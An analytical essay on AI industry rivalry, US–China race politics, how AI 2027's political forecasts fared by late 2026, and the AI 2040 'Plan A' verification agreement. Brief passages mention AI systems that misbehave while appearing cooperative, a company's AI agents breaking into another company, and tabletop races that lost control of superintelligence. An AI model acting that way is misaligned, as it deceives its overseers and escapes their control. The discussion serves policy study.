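The people who run these companies also have a history with each other. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk helped to found OpenAI, fell out with Altman and started xAI. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, and Altman replied by offering to buy Twitter from him for a tenth of that. Musk's bid looked like a continuation of the feud, but by setting a price on the non-profit's stake it also made it harder for OpenAI to restructure cheaply. As with Trump and Anthropic, a personal grudge and a strategic interest can lead to the same action.

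Rivalry also affects how the companies spend on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many AI regulations and has raised more than $100 million. In June 2026 OpenAI said that it doesn't direct the fund. When reporters asked Altman about Brockman's donations, he cited the need to "fight back" against competitors, but Transformer notes that the fund is older than Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs. Leading the Future and Public First also planned to support the same congressman in Oklahoma. A scenario writer who gives OpenAI a political strategy has to decide whether that strategy includes Brockman's donations.

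Fear of falling behind can also lead companies to build data centres that wouldn't pay for themselves. Suppose two companies can each spend $40 billion on a data centre that will earn $35 billion. If only one of them builds, it also takes $10 billion of business from the other, so it gains $5 billion and its rival loses $10 billion. If both build, each loses $5 billion. Whatever the other does, each company is better off building, though both would prefer that neither did. Executives may also copy competitors to protect themselves, since shareholders forgive a mistake more easily when every competitor made it too.

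It is hard to tell how much of AI companies' spending is driven by fear of rivals. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was raising $85 billion for data centres in June 2026 even though some of its existing projects were late, according to Transformer. A company that expects to automate most office work could justify such sums regardless of its competitors. But if fear of rivals drives much of the spending, it could continue after expected returns fall, then drop suddenly once one large company cuts back and the others no longer have to keep up.

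### Trapped or fooling themselves

The heads of several AI companies say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building it. One explanation is that the companies are in a collective-action trap. Each would prefer a general slowdown, but a company that slows down alone loses its position and barely delays the others. Hassabis and Amodei described this trust dilemma when asked about a pause. Axios interprets "Pacing the Frontier" similarly, but calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

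The other explanation is self-serving belief, where people come to believe whatever justifies continuing. Suppose each of three companies thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster if it wins the race and a 20% chance if either of the others wins. Each then concludes that it should race for everyone's sake. That is the best choice given its beliefs, but at most one company can be right about being the safest. The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* warns job seekers that financial and social incentives at these companies might make it harder to think objectively about risk. Harms expects leaders to fool themselves about safety in particular, because AIs that misbehave will also cooperate very well much of the time.

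In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. They warned that AI might become able to build its own successors before most institutions were ready, and wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause its own work if its leading competitors did the same and everyone could verify it.

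They said a pause would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop, and each to verify that the others had. The agreement would have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They thought cheating would be tempting and hard to detect, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company could pause alone immediately, but they argued that this "accomplishes much less", because it would only change which company was ahead.

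A trapped company would say this, but so could a company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up. Anthropic doesn't have to slow down until there is a verification system, and it admits that comparable systems for other technologies took decades to build. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public that same week, when it was worth about $900 billion. A warning that its AI may soon improve itself could impress investors, although a promise to stop work under certain conditions seems unlikely to attract them.

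Some of the evidence that critics use doesn't help to decide between the two explanations. Either would predict Anthropic's growing spending on computing power, since a trapped company has to keep up as well. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* reports that Anthropic also dropped a binding commitment to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures, though FoxxeLabs is a minor website and its account deserves some caution. Either explanation would predict this too, since a company would drop such a promise whether it thought pausing alone was useless or found the promise inconvenient.

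Companies' choices are more revealing when caution would cost them little. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, though her estimate was rough and depends on which jobs count as safety work. Mowshowitz argues that the companies would benefit commercially from investing much more in safety, because customers would trust their products more. If he is right, competition can't explain why they spend so little on it.

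A trapped company should also welcome a regulator with the power to stop everyone. But the testing requirement OpenAI proposed in June gave the government no power to block a release, which is some evidence against the idea that the company was waiting for someone to make its competitors slow down. OpenAI may have changed its mind after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman described as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A regulator that blocks releases also wouldn't necessarily slow companies' internal research.

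The break-in also showed that a company can slow down by itself, at least briefly. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the pause covered parts of its frontier development. The pause can't have set the company back much, because by early September it had released GPT-6 Astra, a large advance. Pachocki still warned that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer".

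Both explanations are probably partly true. The trap explains fairly well why no company stops for long, and self-serving belief helps to explain why companies haven't taken easier precautions. The two explanations predict different responses if governments ever offer a verified slowdown. Trapped companies would accept it with relief, while companies that had talked themselves into continuing would decide that the inspections weren't quite good enough or that AI was still a little short of the dangerous level.

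Anthropic's warning might also be mistaken. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) rejects the idea that software which improves itself will become an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is correct, Anthropic has overestimated the danger, whereas self-serving belief would lead a company to underestimate it. And Anthropic had legitimate reasons to turn to governments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned competition law as an obstacle to a slowdown, since rivals who agree to produce less may be breaking it.

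### Selling the race to Washington

When AI companies say they can't slow down because of China, they are appealing to a belief they helped spread. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces their role back to at least 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

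Other companies used the same argument for different purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". In its recommendations for Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including one for looser copyright rules.

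Some of these people surely believed what they said. Transformer also has connections, which it discloses. Its main funder supported several of the research groups that shaped President Biden's chip controls, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The US government also had its own reasons to worry, because China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The companies also drew opposite conclusions from the race. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that China would fall behind, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world. Lobbying therefore explains the widespread belief in a race better than it explains any particular policy. Officials who believed in the race could still choose between Anthropic's advice and Nvidia's, and they followed each at different times in 2025 and 2026.

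In the trust game described earlier, even a modest change in officials' beliefs can make racing the better choice. If lobbying lowers their estimate of the chance that China will show restraint from 70% to 60%, the estimate falls below the two-thirds threshold, although nothing in China has changed. Racing by the US can then weaken the case for restraint in China. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. The plan's first line said that America was in a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

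Race models and many scenarios start with each government's beliefs and aims and derive the companies' behavior from them. In *AI 2027*, companies also have some influence on the government, since the President's advisers come from the technology industry and OpenBrain assures him that its AIs are obedient. But he already believes he has to beat China, and nobody in the story has to persuade him. If companies helped to create that belief, they might also be able to weaken it. In July 2026 Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. That month Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's, a few days before he signed the call for an international effort to pace AI.

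## How the scenarios' political predictions have fared

By December 2026, the chapters of *AI 2027* on 2025 and 2026 could be compared with events. Its technical and political predictions need to be graded separately. Technical forecasts concern quantities such as benchmark scores or a company's revenue, so they can be a few months early or late. Most political forecasts are about whether someone will take a particular action, such as nationalising an industry, and can't be scored as partly fulfilled if that person hasn't acted.

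### The pace of the technology

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of AI progress with the pace in the scenario. If a change takes six months in the scenario and took eight in reality, its pace is 75%. Overall, the team put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. But the best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

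The overall figure depends on the weighting. Counting all 15 measurable predictions equally gives an average of 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category to keep that one from dominating. At 65% of the predicted pace, the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up most of 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

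An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more generous and found progress only about a month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August 2025 "essentially realized" by the end of September. The SWE-bench result doesn't fit that verdict, which shows that lenient and strict graders can reach different conclusions even about numerical predictions.

The gap has since narrowed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's speed-up of AI research five months ahead of the scenario. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate.

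These grades provide almost no information about governments. The measurements the AI Futures Project discusses cover benchmarks, coding, company finances, computing power and the speed of research. The scenario's chapters on 2025 contain only one sentence about the American government, in which OpenBrain reassures it that a new model will refuse malicious requests. To grade that passage, the project cites evidence of how good real models had become at hacking and biology, but it doesn't discuss what companies told officials.

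Public concern about AI is the measured item closest to politics, and it was the team's biggest error. Other forecasters also overestimated it. Epoch AI reports on a survey in which 421 people, most of whom expected very fast progress, made predictions about 2025. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The survey had no questions about what a government would do.

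In the discussion under the August update, one reader called the error a real forecasting mistake rather than a quirk of the survey, because most people had ignored or dismissed the Hugging Face break-in. A reply suggested that public concern shouldn't have counted towards the pace of AI, since models don't improve more slowly when the public isn't paying attention. Leaving it out would have brought the team's predicted dates forward, because the wrong guess about public opinion had made AI progress look slower than it was.

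### Event by event

The *AI 2027 Tracker*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found after a year that those about computing power and benchmarks were mostly behind schedule, while those about safety, security and governance were coming true early. Its most prominent example is that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws, but this concerns what an AI did. Predictions about governments, the public and companies' dealings with the state have fared worse.

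| Event in *AI 2027* | Date in the scenario | Record up to early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company assures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests | Late 2025 | Any such assurances were probably private | Cannot be judged |
| Export controls and weak state support leave China short of computing power | Mid-2026 | China was short of chips, partly because Beijing limited imports | Happened differently |
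| China's leader begins to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | Companies kept their own projects | Did not happen |
| Over 80% of China's new AI chips go to one site | Mid-2026 | No sign of such a site | Did not happen |
| Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to end the West's chip advantage | Mid-2026 | Any such talks would be secret | Cannot be judged |
| Chinese intelligence steps up plans to steal an American model | Mid-2026 | Washington accused companies of distillation, but plans for theft would be secret | Cannot be judged |
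| The leading company can keep out organised criminals and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | The scenario's own team thought companies fell short | Did not happen |
| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | Anthropic signed a contract in July 2025 | Happened, over a year early |
| Bureaucracy slows the Pentagon's use of AI | Late 2026 | The main obstacle was a dispute over limits on use | Happened differently |
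| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Late 2026 | Much smaller protests elsewhere | Did not happen by early December |

The most important failed prediction was about China. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the events of "China Wakes Up", the chapter on mid-2026, had not happened by August. The forecasters aren't experts on China, but they thought they would have heard if Beijing had merged the country's AI projects. Traders in the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* had at one point given nationalisation a 9% chance, the lowest of the five predictions listed, compared with 70% for the prediction about OpenBrain's revenue.

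The miss is more telling because China's leaders faced roughly the situation the scenario described and made a different choice. The team still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. The scenario's prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind the American frontier was also close, since one index put them about four months behind and the team suspected that the true gap was larger.

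The prediction that China would change course may just be late. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so he expected most events to come later than their dates. The scenario has China changing course in mid-2026, 15 months after publication. If politics moves at the same pace as AI, and AI moves at 75% of the scenario's pace, the change would be due after 20 months, in December 2026. At 65% it would be due in March 2027. But this explanation assumes that everything in the scenario is delayed at the same rate, and the Pentagon's contract came more than a year early, while the hacking skills that might have alarmed Beijing came several months early.

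*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original timelines research, gives the fullest account of how *AI 2027* matches American politics. When Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. Officials in *AI 2027* plan to use the same law in August 2027, but to take data centres from companies that have fallen behind. OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused, which is closer to the scenario, where OpenBrain has friendly relations with the government.

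FutureSearch also compares the blacklisting of Anthropic with a passage about May 2027 in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. That comparison is too generous, because the passage describes a company removing people who might leak its secrets. A reader in April 2025 could not have inferred from it that the government would blacklist a leading AI company. If a grader can match any event to any passage on a similar theme, a long enough scenario will always seem accurate.

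RAND's security scale rates companies by the kinds of human attackers they can resist. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches the third of five levels by mid-2026. The team wasn't sure how to fit AI agents into the scale, but judged that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against them and so didn't deserve the third level. It said the companies might do better if the test covered only the theft of model weights. The scenario predicted the threat from hackers and spies more clearly than the threat of a company's own agents breaking into another company, as OpenAI's did.

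The scenario correctly predicted that many people would turn against AI, but the protest it predicted in Washington doesn't seem to have taken place by early December, although the year wasn't quite over. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people at a protest on 17 September. Opponents had more success in state politics than in street protests. For example, New York's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres.

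### What the story left out

Several of the biggest political events of these two years have no real counterpart in the scenario. They include Washington's reversals on selling Nvidia chips to China, Beijing's limits on importing them, the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, the government's delays to new models, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement and the Democrats' victory in the midterms.

The chapter on late 2026 is only a few paragraphs long, so leaving an event out doesn't amount to predicting that it won't happen. An omission matters if the missing event would have changed what happens next. The midterms might have, because *AI 2027* leaves Congress out partly on the grounds that it defers to the President, and the opposition will control both chambers from January 2027, just before the scenario's most important decisions begin. Beijing's limits on chip imports matter even more, since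 in the story China gathers every chip it can.

A scenario in which each government acts as a single agent with a fixed goal would fail to predict most of these events. The chip sales and the dispute with Anthropic divided the American side, and the Chinese government put self-reliance ahead of developing AI quickly.

### Forecasts from 2021 and 2024

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he reviewed with an interviewer in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He predicted that developers would stop relying on bigger models and instead let them work longer on each answer, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He also predicted the dispute between the United States and China over chips, although he dated it to 2024 and it began in 2022.

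Kokotajlo did worse on domestic politics. The essay describes a flood of AI propaganda and AI censorship that has split the internet by 2026, with liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he is unsure about the propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

Kokotajlo's explanation is also useful for judging *AI 2027*. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating political speech in ways that favoured the left. He assumed that they would continue and that conservatives would build their own systems in response. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, other companies became more neutral, and some executives backed Donald Trump. Kokotajlo had worked out the technical steps by asking what companies would obviously build next, but the same method failed when their political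 aims changed.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is harder to score because the deadline for its main political prediction, a government AI project by 2027 or 2028, hasn't passed. By December 2026 the government was testing models and delaying some releases, but it had not started anything like that project. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a March review for which the AI model Claude did most of the checking, called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the review was $60 billion. But Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction therefore came true if it was about the industry, but was wrong if it was about a single company.

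Aschenbrenner was more plainly wrong in expecting freely available models to fade. Chinese companies still give away models that are only months behind the best American ones, which also weakens his political argument. He wanted American companies to lock down their secrets so that the United States would keep a lasting lead. If rivals can download or imitate something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy protects the lead for only that long. Even a lead that short would matter a great deal in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where two months can decide the race.

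In 2025 FutureSearch expected superhuman coders in 2032, later than the scenario's forecast, partly because it thought governments would intervene and slow development. In April 2026 it moved its estimate a year earlier, to 2031. It still considered the friction with government "very real" but doubted that it would slow development much. The government had intervened, mostly to get AI on its own terms. A few months later officials delayed the release of some models, but a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

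FutureSearch also noted that it had heard little from China, and concluded that China would probably play a smaller part than in the scenario. This silence is fairly weak evidence, as FutureSearch partly acknowledges, because a secret national project would also be quiet. The chips waiting in Hong Kong are stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

Suppose a scenario has ten independent political steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%, which is very high for a prediction about a foreign government.

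Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing to readers but less likely to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher estimate, which can't be right, because relations break off in every case where both events happen.

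Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. He writes stories anyway because spelling out each step can show him that a future is more plausible than he thought, or that it has plot holes he can't fix. It also raises questions he would never have thought to ask.

A story can be a good forecast without being completely right. In the example, the author should expect eight of the ten steps to happen, and has about a 68% chance of getting at least eight. Two errors would therefore be normal. How much they matter depends on how much the rest of the story relies on those steps.

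Political steps are also rarely independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments will treat AI as their most urgent problem. If they do, each step has a 95% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 65% chance. A single step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to about 31%. If the first step fails, governments probably aren't treating AI as urgent, and the chance of the next step falls from 80% to about 69%. By this reasoning, China's failure to centralise should lower a reader's confidence in the story's later Chinese steps.

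Defenders of scenarios reply that a scenario can get individual steps wrong and still get the overall direction right. This is a good argument when different events could lead to the same outcome. Suppose a leading company will refuse to slow down if it has a close rival, and that there is a 50% chance of a close Chinese rival and a 70% chance of a close American one. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 85%. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, it found that the top American companies were within two months of each other, much closer than in the scenario. The pressure to race could therefore persist even if China never centralises.

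The argument doesn't apply to steps that have no substitute. The slowdown ending, for example, depends on two AIs making a deal and two governments accepting the chips that enforce it.

Saying that a forecast got the "direction" right can also excuse its errors, unless someone defines the direction beforehand. On a fair reading, *AI 2027* was right about the direction more often than the specific steps, though not about China, which it expected to centralise and which so far hasn't. It expected the American government and AI companies to become more entangled, and they did. It expected export controls only to tighten, but they loosened for much of 2025 before tightening again. It also expected companies to hold back their most dangerous models. Anthropic did limit Mythos to about 40 organisations at first, but it published what the model could do, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain keeps Agent-2's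 abilities secret.

### What Tetlock found about experts

The political predictions did worse, as earlier research on expert forecasting would suggest. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. *AI 2027* can also be criticized for relying on one big idea, since nearly everything its governments do is a response to AI.

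Always predicting that nothing dramatic will change also works well for the events in the table. That rule would have been right about all four events that did not happen and wrong about the Pentagon's contract. Ten events are far too few to prove much, and some matter more than others. The rule would also be useless for the question the scenario's authors care about most, which is what governments will do when AI stops being one issue among many.

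Tetlock also tested scenarios by asking experts to think through detailed possible futures. They gave too much probability to too many of them, so the total came to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were more likely to do this. Anyone who spends months rewriting one story may make the same mistake. The result is also some evidence against Kokotajlo's hope that writing out the details corrects a forecaster's judgement, though he would say that it works in both directions.

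In later tournaments, Tetlock found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, are consistently good at forecasting political events, at least over a year or so. But Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. A scenario about governments responding to superhuman AI requires skill at forecasting both politics and AI. Skill at forecasting politics doesn't seem to carry over to AI, and the record of *AI 2027* suggests that skill at forecasting AI may not carry over to politics either.

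### When the people in the forecast read it

A forecast about the White House can change what the White House does. Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. In September 2026 a member of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee.

The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a public prediction can be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China will steal an American model if no forecast is published, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the chance by half a point. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30%, and the forecast is wrong because people believed it. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the chance falls by 20 points to 40%, and the forecast is right.

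This solution doesn't work for stories, because in a story the theft either happens or it doesn't. If officials respond strongly enough, both versions can be wrong. A story in which China steals the model would lead them to tighten security and prevent the theft, while one in which the model stays safe would leave everyone too relaxed to stop it.

Forecasts can also help to bring about what they describe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Washington will commit to a race if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast raises that chance by half a point, because officials who expect a race prepare for one. Only a forecast of 60% would then be accurate, which is twice the chance without a forecast. *AI 2027* could make a race more or less likely. Its race ending gives readers who take it seriously a reason to slow down, but those who mainly remember that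 China steals the model and comes within two months of winning have a reason to hurry.

*AI 2027* is presented as a prediction, but it was also meant to influence people by starting a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". If that conversation succeeds, the race ending won't happen, and a later grader will mark it as a failed prediction. So far this problem is mostly theoretical, since it is hard to point to a decision that Vance or anyone else in the government made differently because they had read the scenario.

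*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* looked mainly at articles, videos and posts from the first few days after publication. Many of them left out China, DeepCent and the race between China and the United States. Many Chinese people who heard about the scenario that week would therefore not have learned that it described a race, while Americans who read the scenario itself would have learned how China might behave in one. The coverage doesn't show what officials in Beijing read, and they could easily have obtained the original.

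## Whether a US–China agreement could survive political change

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that, unlike its earlier *AI 2027*, is meant as advice. It follows "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without that agreement, the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030. The agreement would have to last about eleven years, through the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. It would probably also have to outlast Xi Jinping, who would turn 87 in 2040.

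### What the two governments agree to

Plan A is designed for two governments that do not trust each other, so it starts by counting chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the first steps. Owners of large data centres and the factories that supply them publicly declare their purchases and sales. The first declarations cover companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100s, worth about $100 million. Within a year, the threshold falls to about 2,800. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and by the end of 2029 each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. In the meantime, companies stop training new models but can still run existing ones for customers, while technicians fit devices that would detect any new training.

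Research resumes in 2030 under "total research transparency". Companies publish their methods and post logs of what happens in their training data centres, but keep model weights and customers' conversations private. Daniel Kokotajlo pressed for this when some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that auditors who came once a month could miss a dangerous experiment between visits, or fail to recognise one. Rival companies reading the logs would understand them and have a strong reason to object. China would also learn America's algorithms, which is a drawback for Washington, though Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese spies already have them.

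Either government could still cheat with the last 1% of chips. The team considered a hypothetical Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric power station and running on smuggled chips. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Some critics think it could take far less time. Kokotajlo replies that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the big companies could do it in a few months, which would strengthen the case for restraining them.

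Under the plan, companies keep building data centres while the agreement lasts, so a race that restarted in 2033 would go much faster than one in 2029. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that cutting research computing power tenfold makes the final run to superintelligence take six times as long. If the same ratio applies to increases, ten times as many chips would shorten a one-year race to two months, and a hundred times as many to about ten days.

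To prevent this, each government gets the means to destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement the team calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The chips could be designed to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without firing missiles at their owner's territory. Kokotajlo recommends both measures.

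### A wise president by assumption

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as mainly a recommendation, with only the effects of carrying it out offered as predictions. Alexander explains that the scenario follows the rule that America "makes only good choices" while every other country behaves naturally and obstructs America when it has reason to. The scenario therefore assumes a far-sighted American government in 2029 and tries to justify only China's consent.

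The team chose a story because it thinks most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of them succeeding. A list of principles could easily miss, for example, that the race would be faster after an agreement broke down, because this becomes obvious only when a writer has to say how many data centres exist in 2033.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". He is right about how the agreement begins, since the scenario can't test what it assumes. It can still usefully test how the agreement would work afterwards. A harder test would keep the wise president of 2029 but have an ordinary one elected in 2032.

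In about ten of the team's roughly 100 tabletop exercises, the two governments had informally agreed to a deal like Plan A before play began. These games went much better on average, but in roughly two of them a new American administration abandoned the restraint, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. In one of those two, the earlier government had limited computing power without making research public, and safety research had made little progress in the extra years this provided. Two failures in ten games are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, so they are better evidence of how the agreement might fail than of how often it would.

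The authors don't expect Plan A to happen. According to Hamamoto, the supplement comparing the possible plans gives estimates from five authors, ranging from 3% to 15%. The 80,000 Hours summary gives 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes. All five authors thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely outcome, at 25–50%.

### About 6% a year

Friedman reports that the authors' own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This can be converted into a hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* is the same every year, then

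(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.52

and *h* is about 6.3%. At that rate, half of all such agreements would fail within 10.6 years, which is roughly how long Plan A needs. A twenty-year agreement would have only a 27% chance of lasting in good order.

These odds largely explain why the team prefers Plan A to Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier AI. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent halt would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps leading to a race in worse conditions. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something more like Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

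A 52% chance of ten good years is also below the two-thirds threshold for restraint in the trust game described earlier. However, a real government could watch its rival and respond long before the ten years were over.

Political risk varies from year to year. Suppose the agreement begins in early 2029 and has a 3% chance of failing in an ordinary year, and that new presidents take office in 2033 and 2037. For the ten-year risk to stay at 48%, the chance of failure has to be about 18.5% in each of those two years. At the end of 2032, the agreement would have an 88.5% chance of being intact, compared with 77% if the risk were the same every year. A year later, both figures would be 72%. Four years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the agreement would survive the fifth.

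If the president who takes office in 2029 won a second term, the first dangerous handover would come in 2037, when AI would be far more powerful. China's Communist Party normally holds a congress every five years, but Xi could leave power at any time, so nobody outside the leadership can say which year is riskiest on the Chinese side.

The yearly risk of a breakdown might also change as the agreement gets older. Kokotajlo expects the reasons for keeping the agreement to grow stronger every year, because a breakdown would destroy a larger part of each country's economy. But chips and algorithms will keep improving, and Alexander warns that no agreement of this kind can be verified once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI. The risk could therefore fall for several years and then rise.

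### Terms that the next president might reject

Friedman's main objection is that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both governments would accept. Both may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should keep the lead. The plan gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which could make it unacceptable in Washington, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman adds that Beijing might put self-reliance first, as its handling of Nvidia's chips suggests.

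Kokotajlo agrees that sharing algorithms is a serious concession, but the United States would keep its lead in computing power, and he thinks negotiators could adjust the terms until both sides were satisfied. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20% and other countries 45%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, discusses the objection that China might accept equality but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. If so, he thinks there is probably no agreement both countries would accept. He also points out that many past deals looked impossible until they were signed.

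Even a successful compromise may suit only the leaders who negotiated it. The scenario gives the United States about 64% of the two countries' combined share. If the president in 2029 will accept any American share above 60%, and Beijing insists on at least 35% for itself, both will accept an American share between 60% and 65%. But if the next president insists on 70%, no division will satisfy both governments, even if both countries have passed every inspection.

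This is why Friedman doesn't think verification can make the agreement last. As with the commitment problem, inspections can't determine what a government will want later.

He also doubts that the inspections would be ready in time. The project's own assessment is that important parts of the system don't exist yet, but the story reaches near-total accounting in about three years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, however, that governments could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special hardware in each data centre and a jointly verified site for private computations. Kokotajlo says inspectors could start without any new technology by checking that the chips are switched off. His team estimates that the first devices would cost a few billion dollars. Friedman's case is weaker here than on bargaining, because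 money and a year or two of work could solve much of the problem.

Friedman's last major complaint is that the American government in Plan A is too united. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate has to consent to a treaty. Larsen acknowledges that the team is especially unsure about American governance, which is outside its main expertise. A reader of the project's announcement asked why no president takes over the AI companies, since a candidate who promised that might be very popular.

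Kokotajlo comes closest to addressing this when he says that governments can change quickly when they are frightened. He points to the Trump administration, which went from opposing AI regulation to restricting the release of an Anthropic model. This is fairly good evidence that a president could sign an agreement that looks impossible now, and equally good evidence that the next president could abandon it within weeks.

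### Arguments with a destroy button

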